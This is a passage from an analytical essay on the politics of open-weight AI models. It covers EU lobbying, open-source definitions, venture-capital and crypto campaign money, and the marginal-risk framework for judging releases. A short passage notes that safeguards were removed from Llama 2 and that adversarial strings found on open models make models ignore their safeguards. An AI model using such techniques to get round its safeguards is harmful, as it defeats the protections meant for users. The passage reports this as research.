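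The recommendations are not fully consistent. The groups complained that independent auditors would cost too much, but kept the clause mentioning them among the duties for everyone. Also, if sharing weights in a repository does not count as putting a model on the market or into service, a powerful model that nobody sells could be exempt from both levels of duties.

They don't seem to have wanted that result. Creative Commons wrote in its announcement, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, that open development should not exempt people's use of AI from the Act altogether, and granted that openness makes harmful uses available to more people. The final Act was closer to the July proposal than to the April one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some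 duties, but exempts those with systemic risk from none.

### Larger coalitions with mixed motives

In autumn 2023 the argument spread well beyond the people who had worked on these drafts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at the end of October, in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI and the British government's AI Safety Summit. The statement called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and collected 1,821 signatures.

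The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, that closed systems also have flaws and are abused, and that hasty regulation can concentrate power. Their case differed from the April letter's because they did not discuss who is selling what. They offered no evidence beyond an appeal to experience and asked for no particular law. They admitted that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

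That vagueness let very different people sign. Yann LeCun of Meta, three people from Mistral AI and Anjney Midha of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all worked for organisations with money in open models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League were better known for criticising large AI companies. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also signed, as did Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Mozilla also has mixed interests. In *AI Insight Forum*, its president, Surman (2023), described it to the US Senate as both a non-profit foundation and a technology company.

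On 5 December IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 members and collaborators, including universities, CERN, NASA, Hugging Face and the chip makers AMD, Intel and Cerebras. One of its aims was to promote software that lets AI run on more kinds of chip, which would help those three companies compete with Nvidia, the market leader. Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, described a field that had split into camps over openness.

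Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia were absent from the alliance. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had signed the April letter, and Nvidia's chief executive would lead the industry's letter for open weights in 2026. Whether a company joined these coalitions could therefore depend on the issue and the year.

The Alliance later became a more conventional lobby. In June 2025 it split into a research non-profit and an advocacy association, both with co-chairs from IBM and Meta (AI Alliance, 2025). By 2026 the Alliance was telling prospective members that regulation might "significantly block open source AI models" and that their dues would pay for policy work, including lobbying. Top-tier members get a seat on the policy steering committee, but informal volunteer groups like the early EleutherAI are unlikely to have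 one.

### Who may call a model open source

Many of these allies disagreed about what "open source" meant. Where the law gives open-source models lighter duties, the definition affects which companies qualify for them.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. For a trained model, the developer must provide the weights, the code and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Publishing only the weights does not meet the definition.

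The most disputed point of the definition was that it doesn't require the training data itself. The Initiative reasoned that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily start from its data the way a programmer starts from source code. All Things Open adds that EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Requiring the data would also rule out any open-source model trained on private medical records. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* quotes a critic, Zaitsev, as saying that a model is not open source unless everyone can freely get its training data. The critics are right that a description of the data lets outsiders check less than the data would, since nobody could have found the abuse images in LAION-5B from a summary.

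Meta's models fail for a simpler reason, which is the terms of their licences. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that the Llama 2 licence restricted some commercial users, through the 700-million-user clause, and some purposes, through the acceptable-use policy. The organisation's later article, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, made much the same complaint about Llama 3 and accused Meta of promoting its models falsely. According to a post on the organisation's forum, the Llama 4 licence denied Europeans rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta still called Llama 4 open source when it released the model in April 2025, as veda.ng points out. Llama would also struggle to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of open-source software, which requires a licence that lets everyone freely use, modify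 and redistribute it.

The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* reports that Meta answered that openness is a matter of degree. The company argued that large models cost too much for an all-or-nothing rule, and that the few models meeting the Initiative's definition were not among the best. Those may be fair reasons to value partly open models, but they don't explain why Meta needs to call them open source.

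Researchers call it open-washing when a developer presents a model as open source but offers little real transparency or public benefit. Many users care less about whether a model is called open source. On the r/LocalLLaMA forum, Lee and colleagues found "purists", who insisted on replicability or a proper open-source licence, and "pragmatists", who welcomed any weights they could use.

### What large companies gain from openness

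Even a model that meets the strictest definitions of open source may mostly benefit large firms. Lee, Li and Widder review earlier research on open-source software, which found that companies often support shared code because it cuts their costs or lowers the price of products used alongside their own. A chipmaker, for example, gains when good models are free. Widder and other colleagues have argued that even fully open models leave most people unable to take part in developing AI, because a few firms own the computing power.

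Lee, Li and Widder looked for the same pattern in llama.cpp, which was supposed to free people from cloud companies. They examined 7,681 changes the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months but only about 30% by 2026, as company employees and the core team took over. Roughly 800 changes were for Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as for Apple's. In February 2026 the project's founding team joined Hugging Face, whose business depends on remaining the main place to get open models.

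The figures measure engineering work, and the authors acknowledge that they don't measure adoption or revenue. The share of individuals could also fall while their number rose. The code remains free, so anyone unhappy with Hugging Face may copy it and develop it themselves. But they would have to support 17 kinds of hardware, which is hard without the chip companies' engineers.

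## Crypto, venture capital and the freedom to build without permission

The investors who joined the debate in 2023 objected that regulation would let a few large companies shut out everyone else. They did not care much whether publishing a model counted as selling it. The most active of them was Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture-capital firm also known as a16z. It had raised more than $7 billion for crypto investments by 2022, and in December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral AI. Its campaign was only partly crypto's entry into AI politics, though people often describe it that way because the firm had invested in both industries.

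### What came from crypto

Crypto companies build on blockchains, public records that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Anyone can publish a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum without asking a bank or a regulator, and there may be nobody who can switch it off once it is running. Many developers of these programs also believe they aren't responsible for what strangers do with the tools they make. These ideas fit open weights well, since nobody can switch off a published model either.

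It is harder to show that the defenders of open weights got the ideas from crypto. Before Bitcoin existed, engineers had already praised the internet for letting people build without permission. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the firm's case to the US Senate in December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he appealed to the history of the internet and of open-source software, and never mentioned blockchains.

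Some of the same people worked on crypto and AI policy. Chris Lehane, who was behind much of the political work of the crypto exchange Coinbase, became head of global affairs at OpenAI. President Trump gave the investor David Sacks a single brief covering AI and crypto. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, reported that in March 2026 Sacks endorsed a 2024 complaint by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the Biden administration had made an "absolutely horrifying" push to centralise AI.

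There is little evidence that crypto companies themselves lobbied over model weights. AI investors clearly did copy the industry's method of spending money on elections, but they did so in 2025, after the main fights over weights in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels.

### The Little Tech argument

Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz call startups "Little Tech", in contrast to the dominant "Big Tech" companies. They make three arguments against restricting open models: rules with fixed costs favour large companies, open models stop power from concentrating in a few hands, and the maker of a tool should not be held responsible for what its users do. They conclude that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave people free to build and publish models.

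The first premise is generally sound. A safety report that costs $1 million to prepare would take half the revenue of a company with $2 million in sales, but a ten-thousandth of the revenue of one with $10 billion. The firm's head of AI policy, who had spent eight years at Meta, told Lawfare that large and small companies bear compliance costs differently. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, made a similar complaint to the Press Herald about "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

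But most proposals for AI rules had compute thresholds that exempted most startups. At 2023 prices, a training run above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in President Biden's executive order cost roughly $100 million, and a company with that much to spend could also afford to file a report. The investors' better argument is that startups depend on models they didn't train. If a rule persuades Meta to stop publishing weights, a ten-person company that builds on Llama loses its supply of models, even if the rule doesn't apply to it and it has no compliance costs.

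Casado told the Senate that letting a few large corporations dictate the future of AI could lead to social manipulation and corporate or state "revisions of history". He called open-source AI a democratising force. This is plausible for people who have already downloaded a model, since nobody can change or withdraw the copy on their computer. It is less clear for future models, because only a few organisations can afford to train a strong one, whether or not they publish it.

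In a later essay on American leadership in open-source AI, a16z reported that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and argued that whoever supplies such tools can influence the norms of everything built on them. If so, open weights leave their supplier with considerable power. That may be a good reason for America to publish more models, but it is a different argument from the claim that open weights disperse power.

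Andreessen Horowitz has a large stake in the outcome and has been open about it. In its letter opposing California's SB 1047, the firm mentioned investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones.

### Tornado Cash and the makers of tools

The third premise is the closest to crypto, whose programmers had been fighting over it in court. Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum, pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. Some people use it for ordinary financial privacy. North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen funds, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which barred Americans from using it.

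By then the developers had given up the power to change the core of the program, so they could not have blocked the hackers. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because sanctions law applies to property and a program nobody can control isn't anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

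The software's developers fared worse in court. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges.

Open weights are similar in that the developers lose control on publication, honest people and criminals use the same file, and the government has no one it can order to stop the criminals. Publishers of weights have a stronger case in one respect. Prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners kept running a business around the program, with a website and a share in the profits. Someone who uploads weights and does nothing further is much more like a person who only wrote the code.

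The analogy between Tornado Cash and open model weights fails because the possible harms differ in size. Tornado Cash can hide who paid whom, whereas MIRI and others fear that a future model could help someone kill a great many people. Most legal systems let anyone sell a hammer but not explosives, so the principle that toolmakers are not answerable for misuse is at best a default for tools of ordinary danger, and the dispute is over whether powerful models will remain in that class. Detection also differs, because transfers through Tornado Cash still appear on a public ledger that investigators can study for patterns, while a model running on a private computer leaves no public record.

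*Van Loon* is also a narrower precedent than its supporters sometimes suggest. The judges interpreted a statute on foreign property, which Congress could amend, and did not decide whether software authors are responsible for what their users do.

### The Senate and the letter to President Biden

Andreessen had published his own version of the argument in June 2023, in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists, comparing people who sincerely feared an AI catastrophe to the Baptists and the chief executives who wanted licensing to the bootleggers. He wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

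On 24 October he took part in a Senate forum on AI innovation. Max Tegmark, at the other end of the debate, also submitted a statement (Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*). Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called that March for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Biden signed his executive order on AI six days later, and within the week Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest. Besides the firm's founders, the signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Several had money at stake, since Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Replit and was about to invest in Mistral. Lütke objected more broadly, writing on Twitter that "AI regulation is a terrible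 idea".

McNamara (2023), an engineer who counted himself among the signatories, wrote in *Open Source AI* that they thought the order's definitions were too broad and would burden open-source developers. Casado told the Press Herald that having to report to the government would make new technology more expensive to develop.

The order's immediate effects were milder than that suggests. It required reports but did not forbid anyone to publish weights, and the reporting duty started at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released the following July, would have needed more than two and a half times as much compute to reach that threshold. The signatories had a stronger case about the future, because the order's general definition of a dual-use foundation model referred to models with tens of billions of parameters, a size many open developers could reach, and officials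 were free to lower the reporting threshold. Horowitz was still criticizing the order in February 2024, when he told Axios (2024) that parts of it, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

### The claim that the black box had been opened

The letter also contained a factual error. Researchers call a neural network a black box because they can see every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. The signatories told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Andreessen Horowitz repeated the sentence in evidence to the UK Parliament. In December, Casado told the Senate forum that the industry had "now solved this problem" and that this ensured "the integrity of open source code models".

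The claim filled a gap in the firm's argument. Casado had written that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read the code and spot the flaws, but nobody can read model weights that way. If researchers could explain what the weights do, the comparison with ordinary software would work, and the objection by Seger and colleagues that flaws in models take longer to study would be much weaker. Without such an explanation, outsiders could still test and probe a model with public weights, which is useful, but much less so than reading source code.

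Researchers who work on the problem immediately rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that tries to explain how models work internally, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later wrote, in an essay quoted by Tech Policy Press, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, reports that when people asked the signatories about the statement, Casado conceded that it wasn't true. Carmack explained that he had not proofread the letter, and called the sentence "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government. Both are committed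 opponents of the firm, but they quote Carmack directly.

The error weakens the claim that openness makes models safe, but not the points about fixed costs and concentrated power, which don't depend on anyone understanding neural networks. Carmack's answer also suggests that some people signed because they liked the conclusion, without much regard for the reasons.

### The Little Tech agenda

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that the firm would start donating to political candidates who were optimistic about technology. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published the following July, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, whatever their party.

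This text does connect crypto to AI directly. The founders accused regulators of using "brute force investigations, prosecutions, intimidation, and threats" against blockchain companies, and warned that agencies were getting approval to do the same to AI. The agenda does not mention open-source AI, although the founders had campaigned for it since the previous year. Eleven days later they discussed blockchain, crypto and AI together in a podcast, *Trump Vs. Biden*, and endorsed Trump.

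Their complaint that regulators were stopping large companies from buying startups fits badly with the argument about concentrated power. Venture firms often make their money when a larger company buys a startup they have invested in, so they had reason to object. Someone whose main worry was a few corporations controlling AI would probably welcome the regulators' caution. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, treated the whole programme as the firm's financial interest in disguise. That goes too far, since the point about fixed costs is true whoever makes it, but the founders did seem to drop their concern for competition when it conflicted with their own profits.

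On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, Little Tech and Big Tech issued a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The founders of Andreessen Horowitz signed it with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They asked for rules focused on the misuse of AI, regulation only where the benefits exceed the costs, and a framework that protects open source. A year earlier, when reporters asked about the executive order, Microsoft had pointed them to Smith's testimony in favour of licensing AI, but there was no mention of licensing in the joint statement.

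Microsoft was the largest backer of OpenAI, but it gave up little by signing. The four men also wanted developers to be free to choose how to distribute their models, which protects closed models as much as open ones.

### Fairshake's method

Andreessen Horowitz had meanwhile been funding a more forceful kind of politics. Karpf counted nearly $50 million from the firm to political committees by July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Fairshake's other large donors included Coinbase and the payments company Ripple.

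Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. A person familiar with the approach told the New Yorker that the group helps politicians who favour crypto and tears apart those who oppose it. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat from California, in a Senate primary. Few voters cared about crypto, so many of the group's advertisements didn't mention it and attacked candidates on whatever subject might hurt them. Other politicians would still know why the group had spent the money. One advertisement called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from drug and oil companies.

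Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the group inflates this rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which also rewards their loyalty. In 2026 it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its worst defeat was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake had taken credit when he lost his seat in 2024.

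Whether the method works can't be judged from win rates, because its main purpose is to frighten people who never become targets. A Congress friendly to crypto began passing the industry's bills in 2025, but that may also be because Trump had promised to help the industry and his party won both chambers.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and several partners launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and of non-profits that can campaign without naming their donors, with more than $100 million. The partners were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the AI search company Perplexity; and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Josh Vlasto, formerly Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, became one of the two people running the network, which the Wall Street Journal reported was modelled on Fairshake.

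The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state AI laws. These policies would help publishers of open weights wherever a state law threatened them, but they would also help OpenAI, which earns money from closed models. The network is therefore better evidence of an alliance between AI investors than of a movement for open weights.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Their opponents had more money than any Fairshake had faced. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later with money from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not be spent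 on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The table compares the groups' record in the 2026 elections. The first row comes from White and the others from Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

| Group | What it wanted | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Favourable rules for crypto | $154.5 million | Won 10 of 18 competitive races, primaries included |
| Leading the Future and allies | Light AI rules and one federal law | $27.9 million | Lost three competitive general-election races |
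| Public First and other critics of the industry | Stricter AI rules | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, which looks like a success for the Fairshake method. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the industry may have removed one critic without gaining an ally.

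After that the network became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, although it had $34 million in the bank. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Its largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

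Gage says Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That is slightly harsh, since Sataua's list of the most competitive races includes that of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won with the network's support. Gage also warns against giving the critics' money too much credit. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and most of the candidates the critics targeted were Republicans who might have lost anyway.

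The copy most likely did worse than Fairshake because voters had opinions about AI. Fairshake could punish a candidate over crypto because hardly anyone else was paying attention to the issue. In a 2026 exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Opponents could also now attack a candidate for having an AI company's support. But Fairshake itself did worse in 2026 than in 2024, so the method may be becoming less effective. None of this tested opinion on open weights, which played little part in the campaign.

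### Crypto money on the other side

Some of the strongest support for restricting AI has also come from crypto. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that campaigns mainly for AI regulation. It spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who later won a House seat, in the primary, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Ripple was one of Fairshake's largest donors, so money made in crypto was helping to oppose a network that used crypto's own method. In October 2026 Larsen wanted to shut down all data centres, according to KQED's *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI* (2026). In December Larsen asked for an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, according to *Chris Larsen* (McCormick, 2026).

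Crypto donors were paying for AI safety work well before the dispute over weights. In May 2021 MIRI announced the largest donation in its history, about $15.6 million in a crypto token from an anonymous donor, along with about $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. That year Buterin also gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him half the supply unasked. Politico reported in 2024 that this gift had been worth about $665 million. The institute later proposed joint and several liability for harm from advanced AI, which could make publishing weights very risky. Buterin's gift came two years before that proposal, so it doesn't show that he agreed with it.

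FTX, the crypto exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was another source of money. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, committed about $160 million in 2022, some of it to AI safety, and FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Its bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. FTX was bankrupt before LLaMA leaked, so it took no part in the fight over weights, but its money had helped build some of the organisations that did.

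Buterin's own views don't fit either camp. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress, Buterin replied with an essay, *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, though the d also stands for decentralised. He argued that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, encryption and secure software, and be more careful with those that help attackers. He shared Andreessen's fear of a few companies or governments controlling AI, but he also thought superintelligent AI could end humanity.

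In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested starting by making users liable for harm, because they decide what a model does. That is close to the Little Tech view of toolmakers. But he went much further than Andreessen would by proposing that, if liability proved insufficient, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, perhaps with chips that stop working without regular approval from international bodies.

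His view of open weights depends on model size. In May 2024 he argued that open models that run on ordinary people's computers are a hedge against a future in which a few central servers read and control most human thought, and that they are much less dangerous than the projects of large companies and armies. He liked the principle of exempting small models and regulating large ones, but worried that such laws would eventually treat every model as large.

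## Academic researchers, marginal risk and access for study

University researchers had less money at stake than the investors, but they weren't neutral, because much of their work needs model weights and few universities can afford to train a large model. They also proposed judging each release by how much danger it adds to what already exists.

Marginal risk and access for study are both central to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 23 co-authors published in February 2024. Academics led the work, but the co-authors included people from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which all favoured open models. These co-authors wrote in a personal capacity.

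### Research that needs the weights

A researcher using an API can usually only send a closed model text and read its answer. Someone with the weights can watch the numbers inside the model as it runs, change them and see what happens. In one study, researchers traced which parts of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI published in 2019, produce the right name to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Others compared the numbers inside a model with recordings of brain activity.

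Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors gave two more practical reasons. Companies regularly retire closed models, and after that nobody can repeat an experiment that used one. Safeguards also hinder some legitimate work. One group, for example, needed a model without filters to simulate online behavior, including abuse.

The case for restricting release also depended on this kind of access. MIRI's evidence that safeguards can be removed came largely from experiments on Llama 2, which were possible because Meta had published the weights. In 2023 another team used open models to find strings of characters that make a model ignore its safeguards, and the same strings often worked on closed models. The companies learned of a weakness they needed to fix, but anyone with an open model could now look for such strings too.

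Some studies require a model's training data as well as its weights. Researchers need the data to find out whether a model exaggerates the prejudices in that data, or whether it scored well on a test because it had already seen the questions. Most developers of open models keep their data private, so the research argument supports asking them for more than they now publish.

It is less clear that researchers need everyone else to have the weights. Seger and colleagues proposed staged release, in which a developer publishes a model gradually, and structured access, in which approved researchers and auditors get deeper access than the public. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November 2019, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. Structured access could support many studies of a model's internal workings, but the developer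 would decide who gets access and for how long, and it might reject a project that could embarrass it. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that these alternatives had shortcomings. Publishing the weights is clearly better for research when a model is not especially dangerous, but if a model could help someone start a pandemic, a slow application process would be a minor drawback by comparison.

### The six steps

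The group judged a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds. A Stanford policy brief by several of the same researchers had proposed the idea in December 2023, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The February paper turned it into six steps based on threat analysis in computer security, and NTIA later used the concept in its report.

The paper works through two cases. The table shows what it found at each step.

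| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, alone or working for a state, search programs for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already had Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
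| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for people who report flaws | Online platforms can remove the images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals doing this with open models | Users adapt open models to one person's face with little skill, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone, but platforms can remove versions made for this purpose |
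| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools | Existing models will stay in use whatever later ones do |

The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for intimate images. Nobody can withdraw an open model after release in either case, so the difference came from how each harm happens. The finding on software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, well before the industry came to expect dangerous hacking abilities in open models.

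Kapoor and Bommasani's group also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They found that Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks didn't compare open models with closed ones or with information on the internet, and that a study warning that open models could spread knowledge of pandemic viruses had the same gap. The only analysis they scored as complete was Stanford Internet Observatory's work on computer-generated child abuse images, which found that most of the images came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open model.

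The paper adds that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. But someone has to decide what to do while the evidence is missing. The paper argues that policymakers should wait until research has shown that the marginal risk is significant. A person who worries most about irreversible mistakes would instead put the burden of proof on the publisher. The framework can't settle that disagreement. The paper's standard of evidence also weakens its own case for openness, since it says the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented.

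The authors also noted that the framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't assess a danger that nobody has thought of. They left out takeover by an AI system, which they considered speculative but which was much of what MIRI feared. The method would be awkward to apply to takeover anyway, because there is no baseline for losing control of an AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out.

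### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how the test works. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to trick small companies into paying false invoices, and each success costs the victim $50,000. A new open model raises the success rate from 2% to 3%.

- Without the model: 1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000,000
- With the model: 1,000 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500,000
- Added harm: $500,000

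Blaming the release for all $1.5 million would overstate its effect threefold. But the simple calculation may also understate the effect, because criminals may try more often if the model makes fraud cheaper. With 1,500 attempts, the yearly harm rises to $2.25 million and the added harm to $1.25 million. If companies then improve their email filters and the success rate falls to 2.4%, the total is $1.8 million and the added harm is $800,000. The fifth step therefore covers defences that don't exist yet.

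The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. Suppose criminals could already get the same help by tricking a closed model, and that with that help 2.8% of their 1,500 attempts would succeed. The harm would already be $2.1 million, so publishing the open model would add only $150,000. Compared with a world without AI models, it would add $1.25 million.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends first estimating the risk without language models, using expert judgement and how often such events have happened, and then estimating how much the models increase it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says the increase should be given as an absolute amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

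### When each release becomes the baseline

Now suppose that a regulator allows any release that raises the success rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points over the best model already available. Ten developers publish models one after another, and each adds 0.4 points. Every model passes, but together they raise the success rate from 2% to 6%, an increase eight times what the rule allows for a single release. With 1,000 attempts a year, the yearly harm rises from $1 million to $3 million.

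The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "boiling frog" for the problem that risk can build up unnoticed over a series of releases that each add only a little. It still considers marginal risk useful for keeping rules in proportion to the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter, and calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

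The problem also arises in practice. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of thirteen AI organisations. At least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to comparisons with competitors' models. Meta's policy treats a model as critically dangerous only if a disaster would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that Meta's model cannot qualify once a rival has published an equally dangerous one. Other companies can then point to Meta's release when they relax their own precautions. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note that an airline would not persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

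*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper version of the complaint, objecting that the concept excuses unacceptable risks. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%. Each can truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points, although together they make disaster nearly certain.

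The obvious solution is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the invented example, a fixed baseline would stop the second release, which brings the total increase to 0.8 points. But it would also stop an eleventh model that only copied the tenth. Stopping that model would protect nobody, because criminals would already have the tenth.

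A rule could avoid both mistakes by limiting the total risk and exempting models that add nothing to it. Williams and colleagues explain why it is difficult to establish that a model adds nothing. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, and they know less about a competitor's safeguards. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful to a criminal together than either is alone.

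*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that open and closed models are not equivalent baselines for judging marginal risk, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. If a developer justifies an open release by pointing to an equally capable closed model, the comparison may no longer hold a year later, when the closed model has better safeguards or has been withdrawn.

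Supporters of the marginal risk framework reasonably argue that the increments of risk add up only if society does not adapt. Analysts using the framework are meant to consider better filters, new laws and the help that models give to defenders. This argument is stronger for fraud than for fake intimate images, against which there were few good defences, according to the paper.

The baseline objection is therefore a good reason not to use marginal risk as the only rule, but a regulator that limits total risk also needs to know how much each release adds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations still had no common baseline, so total risk could rise without anyone noticing.

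### Do models help people make biological weapons?

Biological weapons were the most important test case, and two studies from January 2024 featured heavily in the dispute. Both compared people using a chatbot and the internet with people using only the internet.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported the first in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), written for RAND, an American research organisation. Small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, and experts scored the plans. Teams with a chatbot did not write significantly better plans than teams without one, and the experts judged no plan likely to succeed.

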